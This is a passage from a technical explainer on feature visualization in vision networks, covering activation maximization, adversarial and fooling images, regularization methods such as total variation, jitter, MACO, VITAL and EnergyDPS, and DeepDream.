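Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing both the logit and the probability of a class, and got worse images from the probability, as the later Distill essay also reports. A class's probability depends on the other classes' logits too. If p_k is the probability of class k, it changes at a rate of p_k(1 − p_k) as its own logit rises, and at a rate of −p_k p_j as another logit z_j rises. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the rates for the first class are about 0.22, −0.16 and −0.06. The rates always add up to zero, so maximizing the probability pushes the other logits down, in total,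 as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up. An image of one breed of spaniel therefore gains probability by losing features that it shares with other spaniels.

The other suggested explanation is that softmax makes the search harder. When 1,000 classes are about equally likely at the start, p_k is about 0.001, so the first gradients are tiny. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes this problem, because the gradient with respect to the chosen logit becomes 1 − p_k, which is initially close to 1. *Feature Visualization* reports that an objective of this kind was no better than the plain probability, which is evidence against tiny gradients being the main cause. A strong image prior learned from data makes the probability usable as an objective again.

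### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Without further constraints, activation maximization on a modern network produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to the image, but a person sees mostly noise. Adjusting the step size doesn't remove the noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, some of what the unit detects tends to appear if the search runs long enough, but the noise still dominates.

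Part of the reason is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a linear unit has weights of 0.01 on 10,000 pixels scattered across the image, and weights of 0.05 on 100 pixels that form a shape. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Raising each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.1 adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 to the activation. Turning the 100 pixels of the shape from black to white is a clearly visible change, but adds only 100 × 1 × 0.05 = 5.

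The penalty on squared length does not favour the shape over the faint change, because both have a squared length of 100. Following the gradient also favours the faint change. Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight, so its contribution is proportional to the weight squared. The scattered pixels contribute 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 and the shape contributes 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, so four fifths of the gain comes from the scattered pixels.

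Ordinary camera noise does not have this effect. If each of the 10,000 pixels changed by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the resulting increases and decreases in the activation would cancel, and it would typically change by only about 0.1. Following the gradient moves every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, so pixel changes of the same size have a hundred times the effect.

The network's architecture also adds a pattern to the gradient. When a convolution has a stride of more than one pixel, some pixels can contribute to more outputs than others. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its first position covers pixels 1 to 3 and its second covers pixels 3 to 5, so pixel 3 affects two outputs, but pixels 2 and 4 affect only one each. If all weights are 1 and all outputs count equally, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions,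 the alternation becomes a checkerboard. Max pooling has a similar effect because it sends the gradient to only one position in each block.

Repeated steps along such a gradient draw the checkerboard into the image, whatever the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* describes strides and pooling as an important but incomplete explanation for the noise. Later researchers developed many ways to suppress the noise but still disagree about whether it reflects something real in the network.

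### Adversarial examples

The same sensitivity appears when the search starts from a photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They called the results adversarial examples and were able to make one for every image they tried.

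The researchers altered a variety of photographs so that AlexNet labeled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, was 0.0065. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. People could hardly see any difference. The researchers picked the examples at random.

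Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Those made for a digit network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of images in a network with two layers of 100, while stronger random noise caused none. Some also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different images, so they cannot all be due to chance features of one training run.

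Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions, so tiny changes add up, as in the example with 10,000 pixels. They also trained networks on adversarial examples, an approach known as adversarial training, and reduced one network's error on handwritten digits.

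Activation maximization is difficult to use for feature visualization because it is nearly the same calculation as an adversarial search. Both follow a gradient with respect to the pixels. An adversarial search stays close to a photograph, while activation maximization can move as far as its regularizer allows, so it has even more room to find patterns that excite the unit but mean nothing to a viewer.

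### Unrecognizable images that networks classify with confidence

Nguyen and colleagues searched for "fooling images", which people could not recognize but a network would classify with near certainty. Most of their searches used evolutionary algorithms rather than gradients. The program stored the best image so far for each class, altered one of the stored images at random, and kept the new version for any class in which it scored higher than the current best.

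One version of the method altered pixels independently and produced images like television static. The other altered a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which produced regular patterns. With a network trained on handwritten digits, both versions quickly produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

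A copy of AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural images.

The patterned images contained features of their target classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Viewers would not have guessed these classes, but could often see the connection once they knew the label. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. This conclusion fits the repeated fox ears in the class images.

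Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. The network might have learned them better because ImageNet has many breeds. Or the softmax could be responsible, because a confident answer for one breed requires low scores for all the similar ones. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues, but maximized the probability. This produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Regularization made the images easier to recognize and lowered the confidence slightly. Maximizing the score therefore does not by itself make an image look natural, and a high score is not evidence that an image resembles anything in the training data.

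Their explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images, while natural photographs fill only a small part of it. The region assigned to "baseball" can extend far beyond any picture of a baseball, and training does not correct the network's answers for images that far from real ones.

Some of these patterns are common to several networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the patterned images, though both were at least 99% confident for only about 6%. AlexNet and InceptionV1 agreed on roughly a fifth.

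Training on fooling images as an extra class had mixed results. The digit network was just as easy to fool after 15 rounds. For the ImageNet network, one round reduced the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the "fooling" class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing technique.

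### The same procedure on brains

Hubel and Wiesel had to search by hand for stimuli that excited a neuron. Neuroscientists have since adapted activation maximization to this search, but they can't compute a gradient because a living neuron's weights are unknown.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, synthesized images without using the gradient. They used a generator, a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and searched for the list whose image produced the most neural firing. A macaque saw 40 synthesized images for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded from its inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The program kept the ten lists that produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mixing and altering the lists. It repeated this for up to 250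 generations, which took one to three hours.

They first tested the method on a variant of AlexNet, where most of the synthesized images activated their units more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. They then ran 46 experiments on six macaques, and the response to the synthesized images changed significantly in 45. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The strongest responses to synthesized and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of these the response to the synthesized image was stronger.

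The program made similar images for one neuron on different days, each with a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish region with dark spots. Of the ten natural images that excited this neuron most, five showed a monkey's head and torso. At another site, photographs of a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown evoked a slightly stronger response than anything the program made. The generator produces only the kinds of images it has learned to make, so these experiments could have missed stimuli outside its range.

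Other researchers first build a model of the neuron so that they can still use gradients. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) studied V4, an intermediate visual area in macaques. They predicted each site's firing from AlexNet's internal activations, then synthesized images that the model predicted would produce high activity, as *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes. When shown to the animals, the images drove sites beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. The researchers could also raise activity at some sites without raising it at neighbouring ones, even where receptive fields overlapped, though this control was imperfect.

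Showing a synthesized image to a real neuron is a stricter test than activation maximization on a network alone. In a network, the search measures the unit's activation at every step, so the resulting image is certain to excite it. When the search uses a model of a neuron instead, the image excites the real neuron only if the model accurately predicts responses to images unlike those used to fit it.

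Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the approach to people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels, each containing many neurons. They used about 78,000 features from 21 layers of Inception v3 to predict each voxel's response to two hours of film clips. Before synthesizing an image for a region, they subtracted the average weights of all five regions studied from that region's weights, so that the search would favour what was distinctive about it.

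Images for face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective regions contained buildings and streets. The researchers showed the images for the five regions to volunteers in a scanner. In each of the first two volunteers, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images for other regions, but the difference was significant in only three regions in one volunteer and one region in the second. When the researchers showed images based on one group of four people to a separate group of four, three regions responded significantly more to their own images.

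Noise is a more serious problem here, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of the model may have no effect on the brain. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained version. The two predicted how neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex respond to natural images almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers used both networks to synthesize images that should produce particular levels of firing, then showed them to the same monkey the next day.

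Neurons fired close to the predicted levels for images from the adversarially trained network, but much less so for images from the standard one. The adversarially trained network's changes strengthened the outlines of objects, such as the curve of a face, while the standard network's mostly altered textures such as fur. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* suggests that this is because the adversarially trained network's local coding axes are more like the brain's.

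A 2025 paper found that even the smallest targeted changes tested sharply altered the predictions of brain models built on standard networks, while random noise had almost no effect. Models built on adversarially trained networks were considerably more stable.

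## Choosing the constraints that make the image readable

To get a readable picture instead of noise, researchers restrict the images that activation maximization can produce. *Feature Visualization* arranges these restrictions from weak to strong, starting with an unconstrained search, which produces adversarial patterns, and ending with a search through real photographs, which can't show whether a unit responds to a dog or to the tennis ball beside it. The constraints in between remove some noise but also exclude some images that excite the unit, and the strongest can also add content that comes from the constraint rather than the unit.

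### Penalizing fine detail

The simplest remedy for noise is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced such a penalty, called total variation, for inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, then applied it to activation maximization. Leaving out constants, the penalty for a greyscale image is

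TV(x) = Σ [(x(u+1, v) − x(u, v))² + (x(u, v+1) − x(u, v))²]^(β/2),

where the sum runs over all pixels, u is the column and v is the row.

The exponent β sets the penalty for sharp changes relative to gradual ones. Suppose a row of pixels goes from black (0) to white (1). With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the change happens in a single step or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty for the single step is still 1, but the penalty for the ten small steps is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images, because a sharp change adds little to the penalty when its outline is short. Raising β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier, and they settled on 2. They also capped each pixel's brightness and added a milder penalty below the cap, since pixels otherwise tended to drift up to the limit.

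Blurring the image works in a similar way. In some of their gradient searches, Nguyen and colleagues applied a slight Gaussian blur, with a radius of 0.3 pixels, after every step. Fine detail survives only if the gradient restores it faster than the blur removes it. The researchers also shrank all pixel values by 0.1% per step and reset the faintest fifth of the pixels to their values in the average training image.

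The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves are broad changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves are fine detail. Blurring weakens higher-frequency waves more, which is equivalent to penalizing the squared amplitude of each wave, with a larger weight at higher frequencies.

Both methods suppress real edges along with noise, because an edge is also a sharp change between neighbouring pixels. Images for units that detect fine stripes or crisp outlines therefore come out too soft. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better, but *Feature Visualization* describes the improvement as slight.

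These penalties also leave the repeated fragments, such as the fox ears scattered across a class image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, pointed out that each gradient step both strengthens objects already in the image and starts new ones. They had noticed that very heavy smoothing produced a single blurry object in the middle, so they began with that, then sharpened the picture while updating the central pixels more often than the edges. The images had far fewer duplicates, but the method favours one central object even when that isn't what the unit responds to most strongly.

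### Moving the image at every step

A second family of constraints requires the image to excite the unit even after small changes. Before each gradient calculation, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels (jitter), and may also rotate or rescale it. The search maximizes the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ. It approximates this average by using one new random τ at each step, so the effects average out over many steps.

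Suppose an activation at one position weights four neighbouring pixels by 1, −1, 1 and −1. A fine pattern that continues as 1, −1, 1, −1 across the image gives an activation of 4, and the same pattern shifted by one pixel gives −4. If both positions are equally likely, the average is 0, so adding the pattern doesn't help the search. Averaging over shifts removes noise that raises the activation only when it is exactly aligned with the filters, but it would also remove the pattern if the neuron's real function were to detect that precise alternation.

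Unlike blurring, jitter can make images sharper. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that its random shifts compensate for heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by spreading the gradient over the pixels in between. In AlexNet, jitter made the structures in the "tree frog" image larger and crisper. *Feature Visualization* reports that even slight transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a method that limits high frequencies.

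### Changing the path of the search

Some researchers blurred the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can still build up, but only if many successive gradients reinforce it. Olah and colleagues recognized this as preconditioning, a standard optimization technique that changes the coordinates in which a search takes its steps.

Suppose the image is x = Az, where A is a fixed, invertible matrix, and the search adjusts the coordinates z instead of x. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η in z changes the image by η AAᵀ ∂a/∂x, whereas an ordinary step changes it by η ∂a/∂x. Because A is invertible, one change is zero exactly when the other is, so the two searches have the same peaks but approach them along different paths.

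The earlier unit with weights 3 and 4 illustrates this. The ordinary search moved straight toward the unit's best image, (3, 4), and reached (2.625, 3.5) after three steps. The same image can be described by the average of the two pixels, which is a broad feature, and half their difference, which is a fine one. If each step in these new coordinates covers half the remaining distance for the average but only a tenth for the difference, the search passes through (1.70, 1.80), (2.53, 2.72) and (2.93, 3.20). It is still heading for (3, 4), but after three steps the two pixels are nearly equal. In a deep network with many peaks, a different path can also lead to a different peak.

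*Feature Visualization* recommends optimizing the image in coordinates that are uncorrelated in natural images and vary by equal amounts. Pixel values are a poor choice because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Fourier waves are uncorrelated as long as the relationship between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so the method rescales them to have equal energy in the new coordinates. A step of a given size then changes broad waves much more than fine ones. Red, green and blue values are also correlated, so Olah and colleagues measured their correlations in the training set and used them to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

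The resulting images looked much better and developed faster, although the researchers warned that comparing the methods fairly is difficult because each needs its own settings. They were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the runs grew exponentially longer, which suggests it was merely slow. But when they turned off every other constraint, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine noise. Both observations are possible if searches stop well short of the peak, as in the two-pixel example, where the fine component arrives last.

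### The 2017 recipe

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from one procedure, which combines preconditioning with random transformations:

1. Start from random noise, stored in the Fourier and colour coordinates described above.
2. Convert it to pixels and pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
3. Shift the image at random by up to 16 pixels.
4. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
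5. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
6. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
7. Crop off the padding.
8. Run the result through the network and compute the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the Fourier and colour coordinates.
9. Update the coordinates with Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each coordinate to its recent gradients, at a learning rate of 0.05.
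10. Repeat steps 2 to 9 until the image has had 2,560 updates.

The scales and angles alone give 55 combinations, so a pattern has to excite the unit across many slightly different views. But the changes are small enough that an image of an upright dog does not have to excite the unit when it is upside down or twice as large.

Researchers still use these techniques. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method, with its default transformations, to visualize directions for concepts such as "pool table" and "horse". *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values to visualize the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few items from a large dictionary. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies jitter, rotation, scaling and total variation to the compressed representation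 inside a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

### Letting a second network draw the image

All the constraints so far are simple rules written by hand. A stronger option is to learn from data what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) did this in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* with a generator G, the kind of network that Ponce and colleagues later used with macaques. G takes as input a list of numbers called a code.

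Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations in the first fully connected layer of a close copy of AlexNet. The training rewarded it for matching the original pixels, for matching the photograph's activations in the network, and for producing images that another network could not distinguish from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues then fixed the generator's weights and searched for the best code y:

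y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

The gradient runs from the unit back to the image, as before, and then through the generator to the code. Pixels never change independently, so the search can only produce images that the generator can generate. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs, which substantially improved the images.

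The results, such as a table lamp with a shade and base, looked far more like photographs than earlier synthesized images. Generators that used codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those that used codes from fully connected layers produced coherent scenes. The researchers suggested that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region, so the search can't easily control how many robins appear in the whole image. A number in a fully connected code can affect the entire image.

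A prior this strong also makes class probability a useful target. Images made by maximizing the logits for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" looked almost the same. In preliminary tests, maximizing the probabilities produced a distinct pattern for each class, although the researchers could not yet fully interpret the differences.

However, the method handled the faces of people and animals worse than the hand-written constraints did. Image quality also fell when the network was less like AlexNet. Images were poorer for InceptionV1 and poorer still for a 50-layer ResNet. This could be due to the mismatch with the generator or to the networks' greater depth, which may weaken the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its unit and how recognizable it was, so the settings can't be chosen by activation alone.

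### One unit, several facets

A clear image can still mislead, because a unit may respond to several kinds of input and a search normally finds only one. In InceptionV1, the image from an ordinary search for unit 143 of mixed4a shows a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

Repeating the search from new random noise may not help, since Erhan and colleagues found that most of their runs ended at the same pattern. An alternative is to start from different kinds of photograph. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* does this in five steps:

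1. Collect about 1,300 training images of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the 1,000 images or patches that excite it most out of 50,000 images.
2. Record each image's activations in a late layer for a class, or in the unit's own layer for an internal unit.
3. Compress these activations to two dimensions, so that similar images lie close together, and divide the images into clusters, usually ten.
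4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each average image.

For the class "bell pepper", this gave separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. A search from noise tends to mix such facets, which helps explain the unnatural colours in earlier class images. The pictures for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a cashier and the front of the shop. The network classified some of these pictures more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store", although the search had maximized the "grocery store" unit. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but the facets became increasingly distinct from the third layer onwards.

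This method can reveal only the facets present in the collection of photographs. *Feature Visualization* avoids this limitation by synthesizing several images at once and rewarding them for being different. Each image a first gets a Gram matrix, which records which units in a layer are active together:

G_ij = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j],

where i and j are two units and the sum runs over all positions (x, y). The diversity term is then

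C_diversity = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖),

where vec writes a matrix as a single list of numbers. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two images. It is 1 when their Gram matrices are proportional and 0 when the matrices have nothing in common. The search maximizes C_diversity together with the activation.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and two positions. In image 1, the first unit has an activation of 1 at both positions and the second is off, so the Gram matrix has a single non-zero entry, G₁₁ = 2. Image 2 is the same except that the first unit is active at only one position, so G₁₁ = 1. The two matrices have a cosine similarity of 1, so the images count as identical. In image 3, only the second unit is active, and the similarity to image 1 is 0. Because the matrix sums over all positions, moving the same pattern around isn't enough to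 satisfy the term, and the images have to activate different combinations of units.

With this term, some of the pictures for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples, which included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly confirmed this. For unit 9 of mixed5a, the method produced pictures of several types of ball.

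The diversity term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes. The pictures for the ball unit did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls, though clusters of photographs might have. The term is most reliable when used as Olah and colleagues used it for the fur unit. They drew a possible explanation from the varied pictures, then tested it against photographs.

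The generator method had an even greater problem with variety. Its images of the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, nearly all showed a close-up against a green background, much like the nine photographs that excited the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for a single best image with a process that keeps moving among good ones. In its simplest form, each step is

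x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(class | x)/∂x + noise.

The first term moves the image towards more probable images in general, the second moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise helps the search explore. They estimated the first term with a network trained to remove noise from images, because its corrections point roughly towards more probable images. Earlier methods fit the same formula. Leaving out the first and third terms gives plain activation maximization, and penalizing the image's squared length corresponds to using a very crude p(x).

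The best version applied these steps to the generator's code instead of to the pixels. It produced much more varied images, even though ε₁ was only 0.00001, compared with 1 for ε₂, and the noise was close to zero. A larger ε₁ made the images more generic. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier researchers had labelled a face detector, the images included human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

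Several facets can also explain why a picture shows no complete object. The generator in the 2016 study drew "school bus" as a partial view, and only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed the bus in a standard, complete view. The share was 49% for "brambling", a bird that the generator drew well. The researchers moved the standard views of school bus and four other poorly drawn classes into separate classes and trained a new network. The images for the new school bus class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, so the same generator could draw a whole bus once the unit had learned from consistent examples.

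### Fixing the amount of detail: MACO

The 2017 recipe works poorly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make images for every ImageNet class with a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, an excess the researchers had not seen with older networks such as VGG. Preconditioning slows the growth of fine detail but does not prevent it, and adding more transformations did not solve the problem.

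Their method, MACO, prevents it directly. Each wave in the Fourier transform has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))].

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and E_τ is the average over random transformations. Only the phase varies, so the total amount of fine detail stays the same throughout. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phase because experiments on human vision show that people recognize objects mainly by it. MACO has half as many numbers to optimize, needs no penalty weight λ, and uses only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. The researchers ran it for 256 steps, a tenth as many as in the 2017 recipe.

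The researchers tested 500 class images per network by showing them to six other classifiers. When the images were made with a version of ResNet, VGG16 recognized 90% of the MACO images and 20% of those from the 2017 method. With a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. An image that several networks recognize is less likely to exploit a quirk of one of them. However, the test covers only output classes, and they stress that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

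Fel and colleagues also measured how much making the images readable lowers the logit. When they removed the cropping and then the noise, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs.

The fixed magnitudes also exclude some images that might activate a unit more strongly. MACO cannot produce a pure grating, even for a unit that responds best to one, because a grating puts nearly all its energy into one frequency and every MACO image must contain the average photograph's share of every frequency. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some features may require images whose spectrum differs from that of natural images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the units behind a prediction.

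### Matching the activations of real images: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with matching to reference images. The references are either random photographs of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the patches that activate it most. The method adjusts a synthesized image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

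Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at three positions in the synthesized image, and the sorted activations for the reference are 0, 1 and 5. The method pairs the values in order of size, so the targets are 0, 5 and 1. It then minimizes the average squared difference, which here is (0.2² + 4.1² + 0.6²) / 3 ≈ 5.7. With several references, the targets are the averages of their sorted values. The matching ignores where the activations occur, so it does not copy the layout of a photograph. It also discourages repetition, because an image full of dog heads has far more strong activations than a photograph of one dog.

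Matching alone would also reproduce irrelevant content. If a unit detects birds' beaks and most of the reference photographs contain grass, the grass would appear in the picture. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score. It calculates these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the unit's response back through the network. The more accurate the scores, the better this removes the grass. Small penalties on total variation and squared length remove the remaining noise.

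ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's class images, 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of those from the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. These comparisons favour VITAL partly because it fits its images to photographs of the correct class. MACO's low score also contrasts with the high recognition rates Fel and colleagues reported. The two studies used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, so the scores seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

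VITAL is close to the strong end of the scale. It needs suitable photographs, so it is less able than a search from noise to reveal a preference for something that doesn't appear in photographs. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image and two to three minutes to produce an image of an internal unit, while MACO takes less than half a minute.

### Sampling typical images: EnergyDPS

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods in terms of probability. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the peak of exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as an image prior, so every regularizer contains an assumption about which images are likely. Total variation, for example, treats a uniform grey image as the most likely.

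The peak of a distribution may also look nothing like a typical sample from it. If each of 10,000 pixels varies independently around grey according to a bell curve, the most probable image is plain grey, but almost every image drawn from the distribution looks like television static. An image that maximizes an activation can be just as unrepresentative of what normally excites the unit.

Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples instead of looking for the peak. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and ask for a new distribution, q(x), with a higher average activation. Many distributions would qualify, so they choose the one closest to p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). The solution is

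q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where s(x) is the activation, β is a number that sets its influence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher required average gives a larger β.

Suppose that 90% of all images are streets with an activation of 0, 9% are dogs with an activation of 2, and 1% are close-ups of fur with an activation of 4. At β = 1, the weights of the three groups are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.665 and 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.546. Dividing each weight by the total of about 2.11 gives the second row of the table.

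| β | Streets (activation 0) | Dogs (activation 2) | Fur (activation 4) | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 3.62 |

At β = 1, ten samples would show about four streets, three dogs and three close-ups of fur, and a viewer might conclude that the unit has no clear preference. At β = 2, about eight of the ten would show fur. The unit and the prior are the same in both cases, so the viewer's impression of the unit depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

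Choosing photographs by a cutoff is even more sensitive. Keeping every photograph with an activation of at least 2 gives 90% dogs and 10% fur, but a cutoff slightly above 2 gives only fur. With the formula, a small change in β changes the proportions only slightly.

Nobody can list all images with their probabilities, so the method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model as the prior. The model starts from noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation on that estimate, and shifts the current image in that direction by an amount proportional to β. This update resembles the one in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which has separate terms for the prior, the target and the noise.

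Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a 2025 vision model. For a fair comparison, they tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42. Four people who did not know which method had made the images rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92.

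The quality measure gives higher scores to images that look like good photographs, which a diffusion model produces anyway. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than activation maximization. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural patterns that influence the network.

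## DeepDream: amplifying what a network finds in a photograph

The constraints described so far help researchers make a readable image of one chosen unit. DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015, follows the same kind of gradient, but it starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns a whole layer already responds to. For example, a cloud that looks faintly like a bird gradually turns into a detailed bird. Far more people saw these pictures than anything else from this field, and many took them as a sign that networks dream.

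### From small copies to the full picture

Google's example code, the notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, applies InceptionV1 to a photograph of the sky 1,024 pixels wide:

1. Choose a layer. The default is the output of mixed4c, in the middle of the network.
2. Make three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the last. The four widths are then 1,024, 731, 522 and 373 pixels.
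3. Starting with the smallest copy, take ten gradient steps that raise the sum of the layer's squared activations. The code jitters the image and scales every step so that the average pixel value changes by 1.5 on a scale of 255.
4. Subtract the untouched small copy from the result, which leaves only the added detail.
5. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy of the photograph, and take ten more steps there. Continue up to full size.

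The small copies let the layer produce large patterns. A unit's receptive field is a fixed number of pixels wide, so a pattern 100 pixels across fills more than a quarter of the smallest copy and ends up about 275 pixels across in the finished picture. At full size, the same units add patterns only 100 pixels across, so the pictures often contain big animals with smaller ones growing out of them.

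The run takes only 40 steps, compared with 2,560 in the 2017 recipe for feature visualization, and the changes can be subtle. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) shows a plate of meatballs after DeepDream has turned them into dog heads. From a distance, the altered picture looks much the same as the original.

The notebook can also zoom in on the central 95% of each finished picture's width and feed the result back in. By the hundredth frame, the view covers about six pixels of the original photograph's width, so almost everything in it comes from the procedure. Random noise works just as well as a starting point. Some patterns recur whatever the starting image. The notebook compares them to "basins of attraction", states that many different starting points lead to.

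### Why squaring makes faint patterns grow

The code in effect maximizes

L = ½ Σ aᵢ²,

where the sum runs over every unit in the layer at every position. The gradient with respect to the pixels is

∂L/∂x = Σ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x.

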